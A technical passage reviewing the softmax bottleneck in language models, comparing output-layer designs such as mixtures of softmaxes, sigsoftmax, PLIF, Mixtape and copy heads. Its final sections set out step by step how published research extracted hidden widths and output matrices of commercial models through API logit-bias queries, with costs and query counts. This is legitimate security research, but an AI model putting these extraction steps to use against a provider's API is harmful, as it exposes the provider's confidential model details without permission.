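In the later paper, Godey and Artzi instead add a second output mechanism that copies tokens from the context. This copy head compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions and uses a softmax to choose a position to copy from. The model averages the resulting distribution with the ordinary one, using learned weights. At position t, the copy head has only t options instead of V, so it compresses its gradient much less. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary layer lost over 99% of the gradient norm, while the copy head kept up to 85% at early positions.

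Models with the copy head solved the repeated-token task at every vocabulary size. The gains were smaller on ordinary text, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention and the copy head reached its standard counterpart's final loss 1.25 times as fast. The copy head directly helps only with tokens that already appear in the context, so this speedup doesn't measure the full effect of the bottleneck.

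A copy head could help simply because copying is useful, so Godey and Artzi ran two controls on the small model. In the first, they blocked the copy head's gradient from reaching the layers below. Perplexity was 16.34 for the standard model, 15.85 for the full copy model and 16.22 for the blocked version, so about three quarters of the improvement in loss depended on the extra gradient. This is consistent with a gradient bottleneck, but blocking the gradient also prevents the hidden layers from learning features that the copy head needs. The blocked model hardly used its copy head, which could happen even if the ordinary output layer passed on its gradient perfectly.

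The second control replaced tokens with bytes, which reduced the vocabulary to 257, less than the model's width of 576. The copy head then gave no improvement, although the model still used it. This supports a link between the copy head's benefit and the bottleneck. But a vocabulary smaller than the width removes both the limit on representation and the limit on the gradient, so the result doesn't show which one had made the copy head useful.

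Neither paper establishes how much of a wide model's loss is due to the gradient bottleneck. Godey and Artzi also leave open whether the bottleneck contributes to saturation in small models. Both papers come from the same two researchers, so independent tests that separate the two limits would be especially valuable.

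## Output layers designed to raise the rank

The rank limit comes from a single multiplication by W followed by a single softmax, so changing either step can remove it. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several output layers that do this, and most of them lowered perplexity, though it is less clear whether the higher rank was the reason.

The earlier sentence about a farm with one cat and two dogs is a useful test case for these designs. The model should favour "cat" and "dogs" over "cats" and "dog" as the next word. Suppose d = 2 and W has one coordinate for the animal and one for singular or plural, so the rows are (1, 1) for "cat", (−1, −1) for "dogs", (1, −1) for "cats" and (−1, 1) for "dog". These rows form a parallelogram, so an ordinary softmax can't give the two right words a probability above 0.25 each.

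### Mixing probabilities instead of hidden vectors

A mixture of softmaxes (MoS), which Yang and colleagues proposed along with their theorem, computes K distributions and averages them:

p = π₁ softmax(Wh₁) + π₂ softmax(Wh₂) + … + π_K softmax(Wh_K).

The network's last layer produces one vector g. Each hidden vector is hₖ = tanh(Uₖg), where Uₖ is a learned matrix and tanh squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The weights π₁ to π_K sum to 1 and come from a small softmax that also takes g as input. All the components share W.

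In the farm example, two components with equal weights are enough. (The hidden vectors here are slightly longer than tanh allows, but scaling up W would fix that.) Let h₁ = (1.946, 1.946) and h₂ = (−1.946, −1.946):

| | cat | dogs | cats | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of Wh₁ | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Softmax of Wh₂ | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.4804 | 0.4804 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
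| Softmax after averaging h₁ and h₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the control design, which Yang and colleagues call a mixture of contexts (MoC). It averages the hidden vectors, so it keeps the rank limit. The average here is (0, 0).

The mixture's centred log-probabilities are 1.60, 1.60, −1.60 and −1.60. This row is perpendicular to both columns of W, so no hidden vector could produce it through an ordinary softmax. Adding such a context to others that use a single component raises the rank of the centred matrix from 2 to 3, the highest possible for four tokens. The rank can rise because the logarithm turns a single exponential back into a linear logit, but not a sum of exponentials.

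On Penn Treebank, the log-probability matrix had a numerical rank of 400 with the ordinary softmax and 280 with a mixture of contexts (MoC) with d = 280. With a mixture of softmaxes (MoS) with d = 280 and 15 components, the rank was 9,981, close to the vocabulary size of 10,000.

The mixture has a rank of 9,981 but still can't produce almost all of the possible distributions. Its output depends only on g, which has 620 coordinates in this model, so the distributions a trained layer can produce form a set of at most 620 dimensions inside a space of 9,999. The set extends in nearly every direction because it is curved. The training signal that returns to g also has only 620 numbers.

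### Gains and costs of the mixture

Yang and colleagues added the mixture to AWD-LSTM, a heavily regularized recurrent network that was among the best language models of the time. They shrank other parts of the network to keep the number of parameters similar. Test perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 61.5 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The improvement was larger on the 1B Word corpus, which has about a billion training words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a mixture of seven softmaxes reached a perplexity of 37.10, compared with 42.77 for an ordinary softmax. The mixture model also had fewer parameters, 113 million compared with 119 million.

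Yang and colleagues also varied the number of components on Penn Treebank:

| Components | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They regard this pattern as strong support for their theory, since rank and performance improve together until the rank is almost full. But the improvements in perplexity aren't proportional to the increases in rank. The ordinary softmax had a perplexity of 58.95 in the same setting, so raising the rank from 400 to 6,467 lowered perplexity by only 0.33 points. Raising it from 6,467 to 9,981 lowered perplexity by another 2.65. Going from 10 to 15 components added only 8 to the rank but lowered perplexity by 0.36, slightly more than the increase from 400 to 6,467 did.

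The main drawback is the computation needed for K softmaxes over the whole vocabulary. With equal batch sizes, training took 1.9 times as long on Penn Treebank and 2.5 times as long on WikiText-2, both with 15 components, and 3.8 times as long on 1B Word with seven. The mixture also needs more memory, which can force smaller batches. With each model's best settings on a single GPU, training took 6.4 times as long on WikiText-2 and 5.7 times as long on 1B Word.

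### Applying a nonlinear function to each logit

A cheaper approach keeps one hidden vector and one softmax but transforms the logits in between. In sigsoftmax, Kanai and colleagues multiply each exponential by a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), before normalizing:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)σ(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)σ(zⱼ).

This is the same as applying f(z) = 2z − log(1 + exp(z)) to every logit and then using an ordinary softmax. The slope of f is close to 2 for very negative logits and close to 1 for large positive ones.

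Sigsoftmax raises the rank because its log-odds are nonlinear in the logits. In their proof, Kanai and colleagues use d = 1 and three tokens whose weights in W are 1, 2 and 0. Under an ordinary softmax, the log-odds of the first two tokens against the third are (1, 2) when h = 1 and (−1, −2) when h = −1, so the two vectors are multiples of each other. Under sigsoftmax, they are (1.38, 2.57) and (−1.62, −3.43), which are not multiples of each other.

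Sigsoftmax adds no parameters. It can approximate an ordinary softmax if the layer can add a large constant to every logit, because this moves all the logits to where f has a slope of almost 1.

In AWD-LSTM models with d = 400, sigsoftmax raised the rank from 402 to 4,640 on Penn Treebank. Perplexity fell only slightly, from 57.0 to 56.6, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 across ten runs. On WikiText-2, perplexity fell from 64.7 to 64.2. The reduction on Penn Treebank grew to 1.3 points under dynamic evaluation, which keeps updating the weights as the model reads the test text.

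Two other functions in the same experiments show that rank and perplexity are only loosely connected. The sigmoid alone gave a rank of only 1,304 on Penn Treebank, but a perplexity of 48.9 under dynamic evaluation, slightly better than sigsoftmax's 49.2. A function based on the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gave a rank of 8,243 but a perplexity above 200,000, because its gradients were unstable and the model failed to train.

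Ganea and colleagues train the function together with the rest of the model instead of choosing it in advance. Their function, PLIF, is piecewise linear and always increasing. A range of logits is divided into up to a million intervals, each with its own learned slope. Applying the function takes little more than two table lookups per logit.

They also prove that if any function of the individual logits can raise a given matrix to a certain rank, then some continuous, increasing function can too. Even squaring the logits raises the upper bound on the rank of the logit matrix from d to d(d + 1)/2, which is 80,200 when d = 400. But no function of the individual logits can distinguish two tokens with identical rows in W.

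PLIF lowered perplexity from 58.37 to 57.25 on Penn Treebank and from 65.22 to 64.86 on WikiText-2, but each pass through the training data took about 17% and 25% longer, respectively. The mixture of softmaxes reached lower perplexities, 56.43 and 63.33. In Ganea and colleagues' timings, the mixture took 2.5 times as long as an ordinary softmax on Penn Treebank and 4.6 times as long on WikiText-2, although they describe it as needing several orders of magnitude more computation.

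Increasing functions never change the order of the logits, a limitation that rank doesn't measure. A token that can't come first under an ordinary softmax still can't come first under sigsoftmax or PLIF, and the number of possible rankings stays the same. In the farm example, the logits of "cat" and "dogs" have the same sum as those of "cats" and "dog", so the two right words can't both have higher logits than the two wrong ones, and no increasing function can change that. For this W, the mixture solves the problem and the transformed logits don't, even though both can raise the rank.

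### Mixtape

Yang, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Mixtape*, try to get the benefits of a mixture with only one softmax. Like the MoC, their layer averages before the softmax, but it gives each token its own weights. The logit of token i is

zᵢ = πᵢ₁(h₁ · wᵢ) + πᵢ₂(h₂ · wᵢ) + … + πᵢ_K(h_K · wᵢ).

Because the weights differ between tokens, the logits no longer factor into one hidden vector per context multiplied by W. If the weights were the same for all tokens, the layer could average the hidden vectors first and would be an MoC. In the farm example, "cat" can take its logit from h₁ and "dogs" from h₂, while "cats" and "dog" have a logit of zero with either vector. "Cat" and "dogs" then each have a logit of 3.892 and a probability of 0.49, and "cats" and "dog" each have a probability of 0.01.

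Computing separate weights for every token would be slow, so the design uses only four hidden vectors and computes their weights from three sigmoids arranged as a small decision tree. It also uses one shared set of weights for all rare tokens. In the language models, only the most frequent 10% of tokens have their own.

This sharing puts a limit back on the rank. The log-probabilities of the rare tokens come from an ordinary low-rank layer, so on Penn Treebank the whole matrix can have a rank of only about 1,000 + d, far below the mixture's 9,981. Yet the two designs performed about equally well:

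| Output layer | Penn Treebank perplexity | 1B Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.19 | 42.77 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 56.14 | 37.10 |
| Mixtape | 56.37 | 36.52 |
| Mixtape without sharing | 56.33 | 36.77 |

The mixture had 15 components on Penn Treebank and seven on 1B Word. Since sharing made almost no difference, these models can't have needed a nearly full rank, though a higher rank among the frequent tokens could still have helped.

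Mixtape was also much faster to train than the mixture of softmaxes. With equal batch sizes, Mixtape took 5% longer than an ordinary softmax on Penn Treebank and 43% longer on 1B Word, while the mixture took 2.2 and 7.2 times as long.

### Does the higher rank explain the gains?

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. An MoC with the same layers and number of parameters as the mixture had a perplexity of 57.55 on Penn Treebank, compared with 55.97 for the mixture. On WikiText-2, the figures were 65.98 and 63.33, and the MoC did slightly worse than an ordinary softmax. The extra layer alone therefore doesn't account for the improvement. On 1B Word, the mixture had a lower perplexity on both the training and test text, which suggests that it fits the data better rather than just overfitting less. In character-level models, where rank isn't a constraint, the mixture gave no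 benefit.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also reports training an ordinary softmax model with the settings chosen for the mixture. The ordinary model's perplexity rose to 74.86 on Penn Treebank, and the paper concludes that the settings were not the main source of the mixture's improvement. This is weak evidence, because settings tuned for one design often suit another badly. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for each model.

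Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, made such a comparison and tested the role of rank more broadly. They trained each design 11 times with different random seeds. The table gives the average ranks and test perplexities:

| Output layer | Penn Treebank rank | Penn Treebank perplexity | WikiText-2 rank | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
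| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalized sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
| PLIF | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

Generalized sigsoftmax is their own family of functions, each with a slope near 1 for high logits and near k for low ones, and a bend near a chosen point c. Ordinary softmax is the case k = 1, and sigsoftmax is the case k = 2 and c = 0. The version in the table has 22 times the rank of an ordinary softmax on Penn Treebank but lowers perplexity by only 0.08, which is within the variation between runs. PLIF lowers perplexity more, with a rank barely above that of the softmax.

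Parthiban and colleagues varied k and c to get models with many different ranks. The correlation between rank and performance was 0.48 on Penn Treebank and 0.53 on WikiText-2, which they call fairly weak. It fell to 0.24 and 0.21 when they kept only models with perplexities in a narrow range, but restricting the range weakens almost any correlation. The direct comparisons in the table are better evidence that a high rank isn't sufficient for good performance.

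PLIF's gain seems to depend little on whether its slopes are learned. When Parthiban and colleagues fixed the slopes at random values, perplexity on Penn Treebank was 56.82, compared with 56.81 for learned slopes. Both versions fitted the training text worse than an ordinary softmax did, but the test text slightly better. The random slopes probably act as regularization, which reduces overfitting.

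The mixture's gain was large and reproducible, but Parthiban and colleagues point out that its last layer had 620 coordinates, while the ordinary model's had 400. They reduced the mixture's last layer to 280, gave an ordinary softmax a width of 340 so that both models had about 17.5 million parameters, and tuned the regularization of both. On Penn Treebank, the mixture then had a perplexity of 56.39 and the softmax 56.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

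This comparison shows that a mixture doesn't always beat a well-tuned softmax of the same size. It doesn't show that the original gain came only from the wider last layer, because the narrower g also gives the 15 components less information. The MoC helps separate the effects of width and rank, since it has the same wide last layer as the mixture but a low rank. Parthiban and colleagues' version reached 55.81 on Penn Treebank, so 1.27 points of the mixture's 2.17-point advantage over the softmax in the table were available without raising the rank. The other 0.90 points could come from rank or from some other benefit of averaging distributions.

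Yang and colleagues also compared individual predictions. After a passage on international politics ending in "as the days go by the south", the five most likely tokens from the mixture of softmaxes included "africa", "african", "korea" and "korean", while the MoC's were generic words and punctuation. But Yang and colleagues picked six contexts in which the mixture of softmaxes did much better. Parthiban and colleagues repeated the test with more models and 12 further contexts. Whenever a high-rank model had the right token in its top five, at least one low-rank model did too.

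Differences in rank may exaggerate the differences between designs. Parthiban and colleagues counted how many singular values account for 99.9% of the sum of squares of the log-probabilities on Penn Treebank. They found 52 for the ordinary softmax and 81 for the mixture. At 99.99%, the counts were 201 and 1,521. Much of the mixture's rank therefore consists of very small components, though these may matter more than the percentages imply. The log-probabilities were not centred, so the total includes their overall level, which is large and has no effect on predictions.

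Parthiban and colleagues conclude that a high rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their experiments support this for small recurrent models trained on one or two million tokens. They did not repeat the 1B Word experiment, where the mixture's gain was largest and overfitting is unlikely to explain it. Given Mixtape's results on that corpus, full rank is unlikely to explain the gain either.

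### A wider vector or a smaller vocabulary

Widening the hidden state raises the rank limit directly. Yang and colleagues reported that widths beyond several hundred didn't help the recurrent models of the time, which overfitted easily. Later models, trained on far more text, are much wider, which relaxes the bottleneck without changing the output layer.

Another option is to widen only the vector that enters W. A linear map from d to 2d coordinates, followed by a nonlinear step, could raise the rank to 2d. Without the nonlinear step, the rank wouldn't rise, because the widened vectors would still lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Doubling the vector's width would also double the size of W, adding 579 million parameters to gpt-oss. The mixture avoids this by using the same W for every component.

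The opposite approach is to reduce the vocabulary size V. A byte-level model predicts text one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A width of 255 is enough for any next-byte distribution with no zeros, and even GPT-2 small is about three times that wide.

Such a model can also match any distribution over whole words, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, each given the ones before. In the farm example, the model can assign 0.5 each to "c" and "d" as the first letter. It can then give the plural "s" a probability of 0.02 after "cat" and 0.98 after "dog". As a result, "cat" and "dogs" each have a probability of 0.49, and "cats" and "dog" each have 0.01. A single hidden state no longer has to determine both the animal and whether it is plural, because the model computes a new hidden state after every byte.

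A byte-level model needs more steps to process the same text. Without W, gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.03 billion parameters per token, or 3.61 billion with W. If an average token is four bytes long, a byte-level version with the same layers would use about 12.1 billion for the same amount of text. A context window of the same length would also hold a quarter as much text. The saving in the output layer doesn't offset the extra steps, though a model could avoid some of the added computation by handling most bytes with a smaller network.

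*Fast and Simple Mixture of Softmaxes with BPE and Hybrid-LightRNN* (2018) combines a mixture of softmaxes with byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of word fragments by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols. It also discusses hierarchical softmax, an older technique that arranges the vocabulary in a tree and predicts a token by choosing a branch at each level. Every choice uses the same hidden state but has its own softmax, so the log-probability of a token is a sum of nonlinear terms and the bound of d + 1 doesn't apply. Researchers developed hierarchical softmax for speed, and it saves time and memory during training, but a model still has to go through the whole vocabulary to compute the full distribution at test time.

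### Copying from the context

Godey and Artzi's copy head, which gives the gradient a second path, also mixes probabilities, but its second distribution doesn't use W. A token's probability under the copy head is the sum over all earlier positions that hold it. The final prediction is

p = (1 − λ) p_LM + λ p_copy,

where p_LM comes from the ordinary output layer.

The model computes λ in two steps. First, W has an extra row for an artificial "copy" token, whose probability determines the share of the prediction given to copying. The copy head can then return some of that share to the ordinary layer by pointing to an artificial position, the "sink", when nothing in the context is worth copying. Training with the usual loss is enough for the model to learn when to copy, without being told explicitly.

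In the farm example, both right words appear in the context. If the copy head gives each a probability of 0.5, the ordinary layer gives all four words 0.25, and λ is 0.96, the result is 0.49 each for "cat" and "dogs" and 0.01 each for "cats" and "dog". Copying can therefore produce distributions outside the output subspace, but only by adding probability to tokens that have already appeared. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text used for training, about 60% of tokens occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

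Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. At that size, the copy head lowered perplexity by 0.5 to 1.5 points on text extracted from PDF documents, a type of text not used in training. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 63.1% for models with full attention. The largest gains were on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. After further training on instructions, the average score on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests rose from 24.2% to 26.4%.

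The benefit was greater for models with sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends to only the last 256 tokens. Their average on the same tests rose from 18.9% to 24.0%. In these models the copy head also provides access to distant text, so the extra gain is weak evidence about the output layer. But the full-attention models could already attend to the whole context, and their predictions improved even for tokens that the copy head hardly influenced.

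In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the copy head adds only about 0.5% to the parameters and 3% to the computation. Godey and Artzi say that it eases both the rank limit and the gradient bottleneck, but they attribute most of the improvement to its effect on the gradient.

### Why large models keep the linear layer

For the mixture of softmaxes, the extra computation and memory are a sufficient explanation. With 15 components, the model would multiply by W 15 times for every token. Even without counting the small matrices that produce the hidden vectors, this would raise the computation per token in gpt-oss-20b from the equivalent of 3.61 billion parameters to 11.7 billion, and in gpt-oss-120b from 5.13 billion to 13.2 billion. Memory is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, a mixture of 15 needs about 36 megabytes for each position in the training text, compared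 with 1.6 for one softmax, by the estimates in the *Mixtape* paper. Processing the vocabulary in pieces would reduce both figures.

Extra computation doesn't explain why designers would also pass over the layers that add little of it. Sigsoftmax adds almost none. A Mixtape layer with four hidden vectors and separate weights for a tenth of the vocabulary needs about 1.3 times as many multiplications by rows of W as an ordinary layer. In gpt-oss-20b, this would add roughly 5% to the total computation, plus the work of computing the weights.

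A better explanation is that the evidence for these layers comes mostly from models much narrower than today's large ones. Sigsoftmax and PLIF, which need the least computation, had small effects even in recurrent models with a width of 400. The mixture's largest gain came at a width of 900. In the experiments on frozen layers, rank stopped mattering much at a width of about 1,000, and current models are several times wider than that. If a developer has computation to spare, more layers or more training data are safer uses for it.

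Translation models provide some evidence at larger widths. A transformer with Mixtape, a width of 2,048 and 0.8 billion parameters scored 43.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on English to French, the same as an earlier system with 2.9 billion parameters. On English to German, a Mixtape model with a width of 1,024 scored 29.3, slightly below the 29.5 of an earlier transformer with a mixture of softmaxes. These systems differ in more than their output layers, so the scores don't measure how much a wide model's performance depends on rank.

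## Recovering the hidden dimension through an API

Since large models still end in one linear map and a softmax, anyone who collects enough of their outputs can work out their width, d. Many providers keep their models' weights and widths secret but sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's text and returns the model's output. In 2024, two groups independently used the rank limit to measure the width of commercial models. Finlayson and colleagues worked as ordinary customers, while Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) had permission from OpenAI, which told them whether their answers were right.

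### Counting independent outputs

Suppose first that the API returns all V logits for every prompt. No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues does this, but they start from this case because everything else builds on it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Send n different prompts, where n is larger than any plausible width.
2. Stack the n logit vectors into a matrix with n rows and V columns.
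3. Compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … in descending order.
4. Find the position i at which the ratio σᵢ/σᵢ₊₁ is largest. That position is the estimate of d.

The last step handles rounding. In the earlier table of toy logits with a rounding error in one corner, the singular values were about 3.0007, 1 and 0.0003. The ratios of consecutive values are about 3 and 3,000, so the procedure returns 2, the width of the toy model.

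The stacked matrix is HWᵀ, which has rank at most d. Its rank is exactly d under two assumptions: the columns of W are linearly independent, and the n hidden states span all d dimensions. To prove this, take any weighted sum of the logit vectors. Since each one is W times a hidden state, the sum is

c₁Wh₁ + … + cₙWhₙ = W(c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ).

If the columns of W are linearly independent, W maps only the zero vector to zero. A linear combination of the logit vectors is therefore zero exactly when the same combination of the hidden states is zero, so the two collections have the same rank, which is d by the second assumption.

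When the number of prompts n is smaller than d, the hidden states are almost always linearly independent, so the matrix has rank n and all n of its singular values are substantial. After 2,000 prompts, an outsider cannot distinguish a model of width 3,000 from one of width 10,000 and learns only that d is at least 2,000. Finding d takes at least d + 1 prompts, because the first singular value near zero appears only then. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with every prompt up to 2,048 and then stopped growing.

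The prompts hardly matter as long as they differ. Carlini and colleagues used random prompts, and Finlayson and colleagues used single-token prompts and found that about 1,000 more outputs than the width was plenty.

The outsider also doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary. The logits of m tokens depend on only m rows of W, and those rows almost always have rank d if m is at least d. For gpt-oss, which has a width of 2,880, the logits of about 3,000 of its 201,088 tokens would be enough. Using a subset greatly reduces the number of queries needed when an API returns only a few values at a time.

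### Tests on models with known widths

Carlini and colleagues tried the procedure on six models whose widths are public:

| Model | True width | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

The estimate for GPT-2 Small is 11 too low because the model barely uses some of its dimensions. When the researchers examined its final hidden states for 10,000 prompts, they found only 757 linearly independent directions at the model's default precision. At a higher precision all 768 appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. The second assumption of the proof therefore holds for this model only in exact arithmetic. The procedure measures the numerical rank of the hidden states, which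 can be lower than the width in the model's configuration.

Two other estimates are too low by one, within the stated margin, possibly because of the final normalization. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, leaving the vector in a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. LayerNorm then rescales each coordinate and adds a fixed bias vector, which supplies the missing dimension. Every hidden state has the same component in that direction, so if the component is small, its singular value can be small. But Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm, and its estimate was exact.

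Carlini and colleagues used this property to test which type of normalization a model uses. They subtracted the average logit vector over all prompts from each logit vector, which cancels the effect of the fixed bias. The count then falls by one in a LayerNorm model but stays the same in a model with RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. The test correctly identified the normalization in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and also in Gopher-7B, which could have been mistaken for a LayerNorm model because it combines RMSNorm with bias terms. The subtraction also removes any bias that the output layer adds to the logits, which could otherwise raise the count by one.

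### Why the log-probabilities need centring

Real APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits. The softmax denominator adds the all-ones direction to their span, so their rank can be d + 1 unless they are centred.

In the toy model with the extra token "and", the log-probabilities for the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 3. An outsider who counted their nonzero singular values would conclude that the model had three dimensions. Subtracting each row's mean over the four tokens makes the third row the sum of the first two again, so the rank drops to 2, which is the correct width.

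Centring works equally well on a subset of tokens, provided the outsider uses the same tokens for every prompt and subtracts the mean over those tokens. Centring lowers the subset's maximum possible rank by one, so the outsider needs at least d + 2 tokens to see the drop.

An error of one in the estimated dimension matters little when guessing a model's size, but it matters more when checking whether two outputs come from the same model or detecting a drop of one caused by LayerNorm. Detecting that drop requires subtracting the mean over prompts from each column as well as the mean over tokens from each row.

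### Rebuilding full outputs from a few log-probabilities

At the time of both studies, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias option let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers normally used this to ban or encourage words, but they could also use it to move any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

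The difficulty is that raising one logit changes the softmax denominator, which shifts every log-probability. Both groups solve this by comparing each token with a reference token R, usually the most likely one, that receives no bias. Suppose that the customer adds B to the logit of token i. If S is the new denominator, the API returns

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S for token i, and

y_R = z_R − log S for the reference.

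Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown S:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

(The formula printed by Carlini and colleagues has the opposite sign for B, but the one Finlayson and colleagues derive agrees with this.)

In the toy model, the context "Thanks for all the" gives "help", "food" and "fish" the logits 1, 1 and 2. Suppose the API returns only the top two tokens, and a customer adds 5 to the logit of "help". The biased logits are 6, 1 and 2, and the API returns log-probabilities of −0.025 for "help" and −4.025 for "fish". The difference is 4, and subtracting the bias leaves −1, which is the logit of "help" minus the logit of "fish". A second query, with the bias on "food" instead, gives −1 for "food". Setting "fish" to zero gives the vector (−1, −1, 0), and centring it gives (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), the same centred log-probabilities as before.

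The customer learns only the difference between each logit and the reference token's logit. If the reference is the most likely token, it changes from prompt to prompt, which shifts each row of the rebuilt matrix by a different amount. These shifts bring back the all-ones direction, so the rebuilt vectors also need centring.

An API that returns the top K tokens reveals K − 1 new values per query, because one of the K places goes to the reference token. A complete vector takes V/(K − 1) queries. With K = 5 and V = 100,000, roughly the size of OpenAI's vocabulary at the time, that is 25,000 queries for one prompt. Recovering complete vectors for 4,200 prompts, enough to recognize a width of 4,096, would take 105 million queries. Recovering the values of only 4,200 tokens per prompt reduces this to 4.4 million.

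Carlini and colleagues further reduced the number of queries by getting several prompts out of each one. They gave one token, x, a large bias so that the model produced it repeatedly. They gave four other tokens a slightly smaller bias, large enough to put them in the top five but too small to displace x. At every step, the API returned log-probabilities for all five tokens. Each x the model produced lengthened the text, so every step counted as a new prompt. A query with m steps therefore reveals 4m logits.

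The cost per logit depended on how the provider billed queries. A query with a one-token prompt and a one-token answer reveals four logits, not counting the repeated token, which works out to half a token per logit. But gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query, which raised the cost to about 2.25 tokens per logit.

Both groups also worked out how to recover K values per query without the seemingly wasteful reference token, but they found the calculation numerically unstable. A large bias pushes the total probability of the biased tokens so close to 1 that rounding hides the probability left for the other tokens.

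Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API did not always return the same numbers for the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model ran on different hardware with slightly different results. Mixing values from different copies would ruin a rebuilt vector, so they left the two most likely tokens without a bias. The difference between these two log-probabilities doesn't depend on the bias given to other tokens, so it can be used to identify the copy that answered. This leaves K − 2 new values per query, and with four copies a complete vector takes about 133,000 queries on average instead of 25,000. They estimated that collecting 4,096 complete vectors would cost $2,724 with this precaution and $512 without it.

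Once a customer has d independent output vectors, each further one takes far fewer queries. After centring, any new output is a weighted sum of the known ones, so about d of its values are enough to solve for the weights, which then determine the remaining values. For the same model, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new output takes about 800 queries.

### APIs that return even less

Five log-probabilities are more than an outsider strictly needs. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the log-probability of the top token and allows no bias except −1. Lowering the logit of some other token t by 1 shrinks the denominator slightly, so the top token becomes a little more likely. If its log-probability is y before the change and y′ afterwards, the probability of t is

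p_t = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

In the toy model, lowering the logit of "help" by 1 raises the probability of "fish" from 0.576 to 0.665. The formula then correctly gives 0.212 as the probability of "help". But for a token with a probability of one in a million, the log-probability of the top token would change by only 0.0000006, so rounding becomes a problem.

An API that returns no log-probabilities still reveals the logits if it accepts a bias on them. The customer raises the bias on a token until the model chooses it over the token it would otherwise choose. The bias at that point equals the difference between the two logits. A simple version finds this point by binary search, one token at a time, and better versions search for many tokens at once.

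Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needed and how many bits of the recovered logits agreed with the true ones:

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five log-probabilities, without a reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
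| Chosen token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the log-probabilities therefore makes the best method take about 15 times as much work, but doesn't prevent recovery of the hidden dimension. The logits need to be precise because the count relies on a gap between the real singular values and those caused by rounding error. Noise in the logits raises the values below the gap and can eventually hide it.

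### The widths of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues applied the top-five method with the repeated token to five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024. They chose these because they were the only commercial models they had permission to test.

| Model | Width | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
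| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It had never disclosed the first three, but publishing them did no harm because it had since retired those models. It asked the researchers not to publish the figure for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The same queries with more tokens also recover W, up to a change of coordinates, for a few dollars more in the smaller models.

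This is the strongest evidence that the method works on commercial systems, because OpenAI knew the true hidden dimensions. It also shows that these models had an ordinary linear output layer, because a mixture of softmaxes would not have produced a sharp drop in the singular values at the width of the hidden state.

ada and babbage also passed through the normalization test, and both showed the fall of one that LayerNorm produces. The researchers could not run it on the gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had already deleted those outputs for security reasons.

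### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, called 0125, and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. In their tests on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, the drop came exactly at the model's width. They treated the less precise gpt-3.5-turbo result as an upper limit and guessed that the true width was 4,096.

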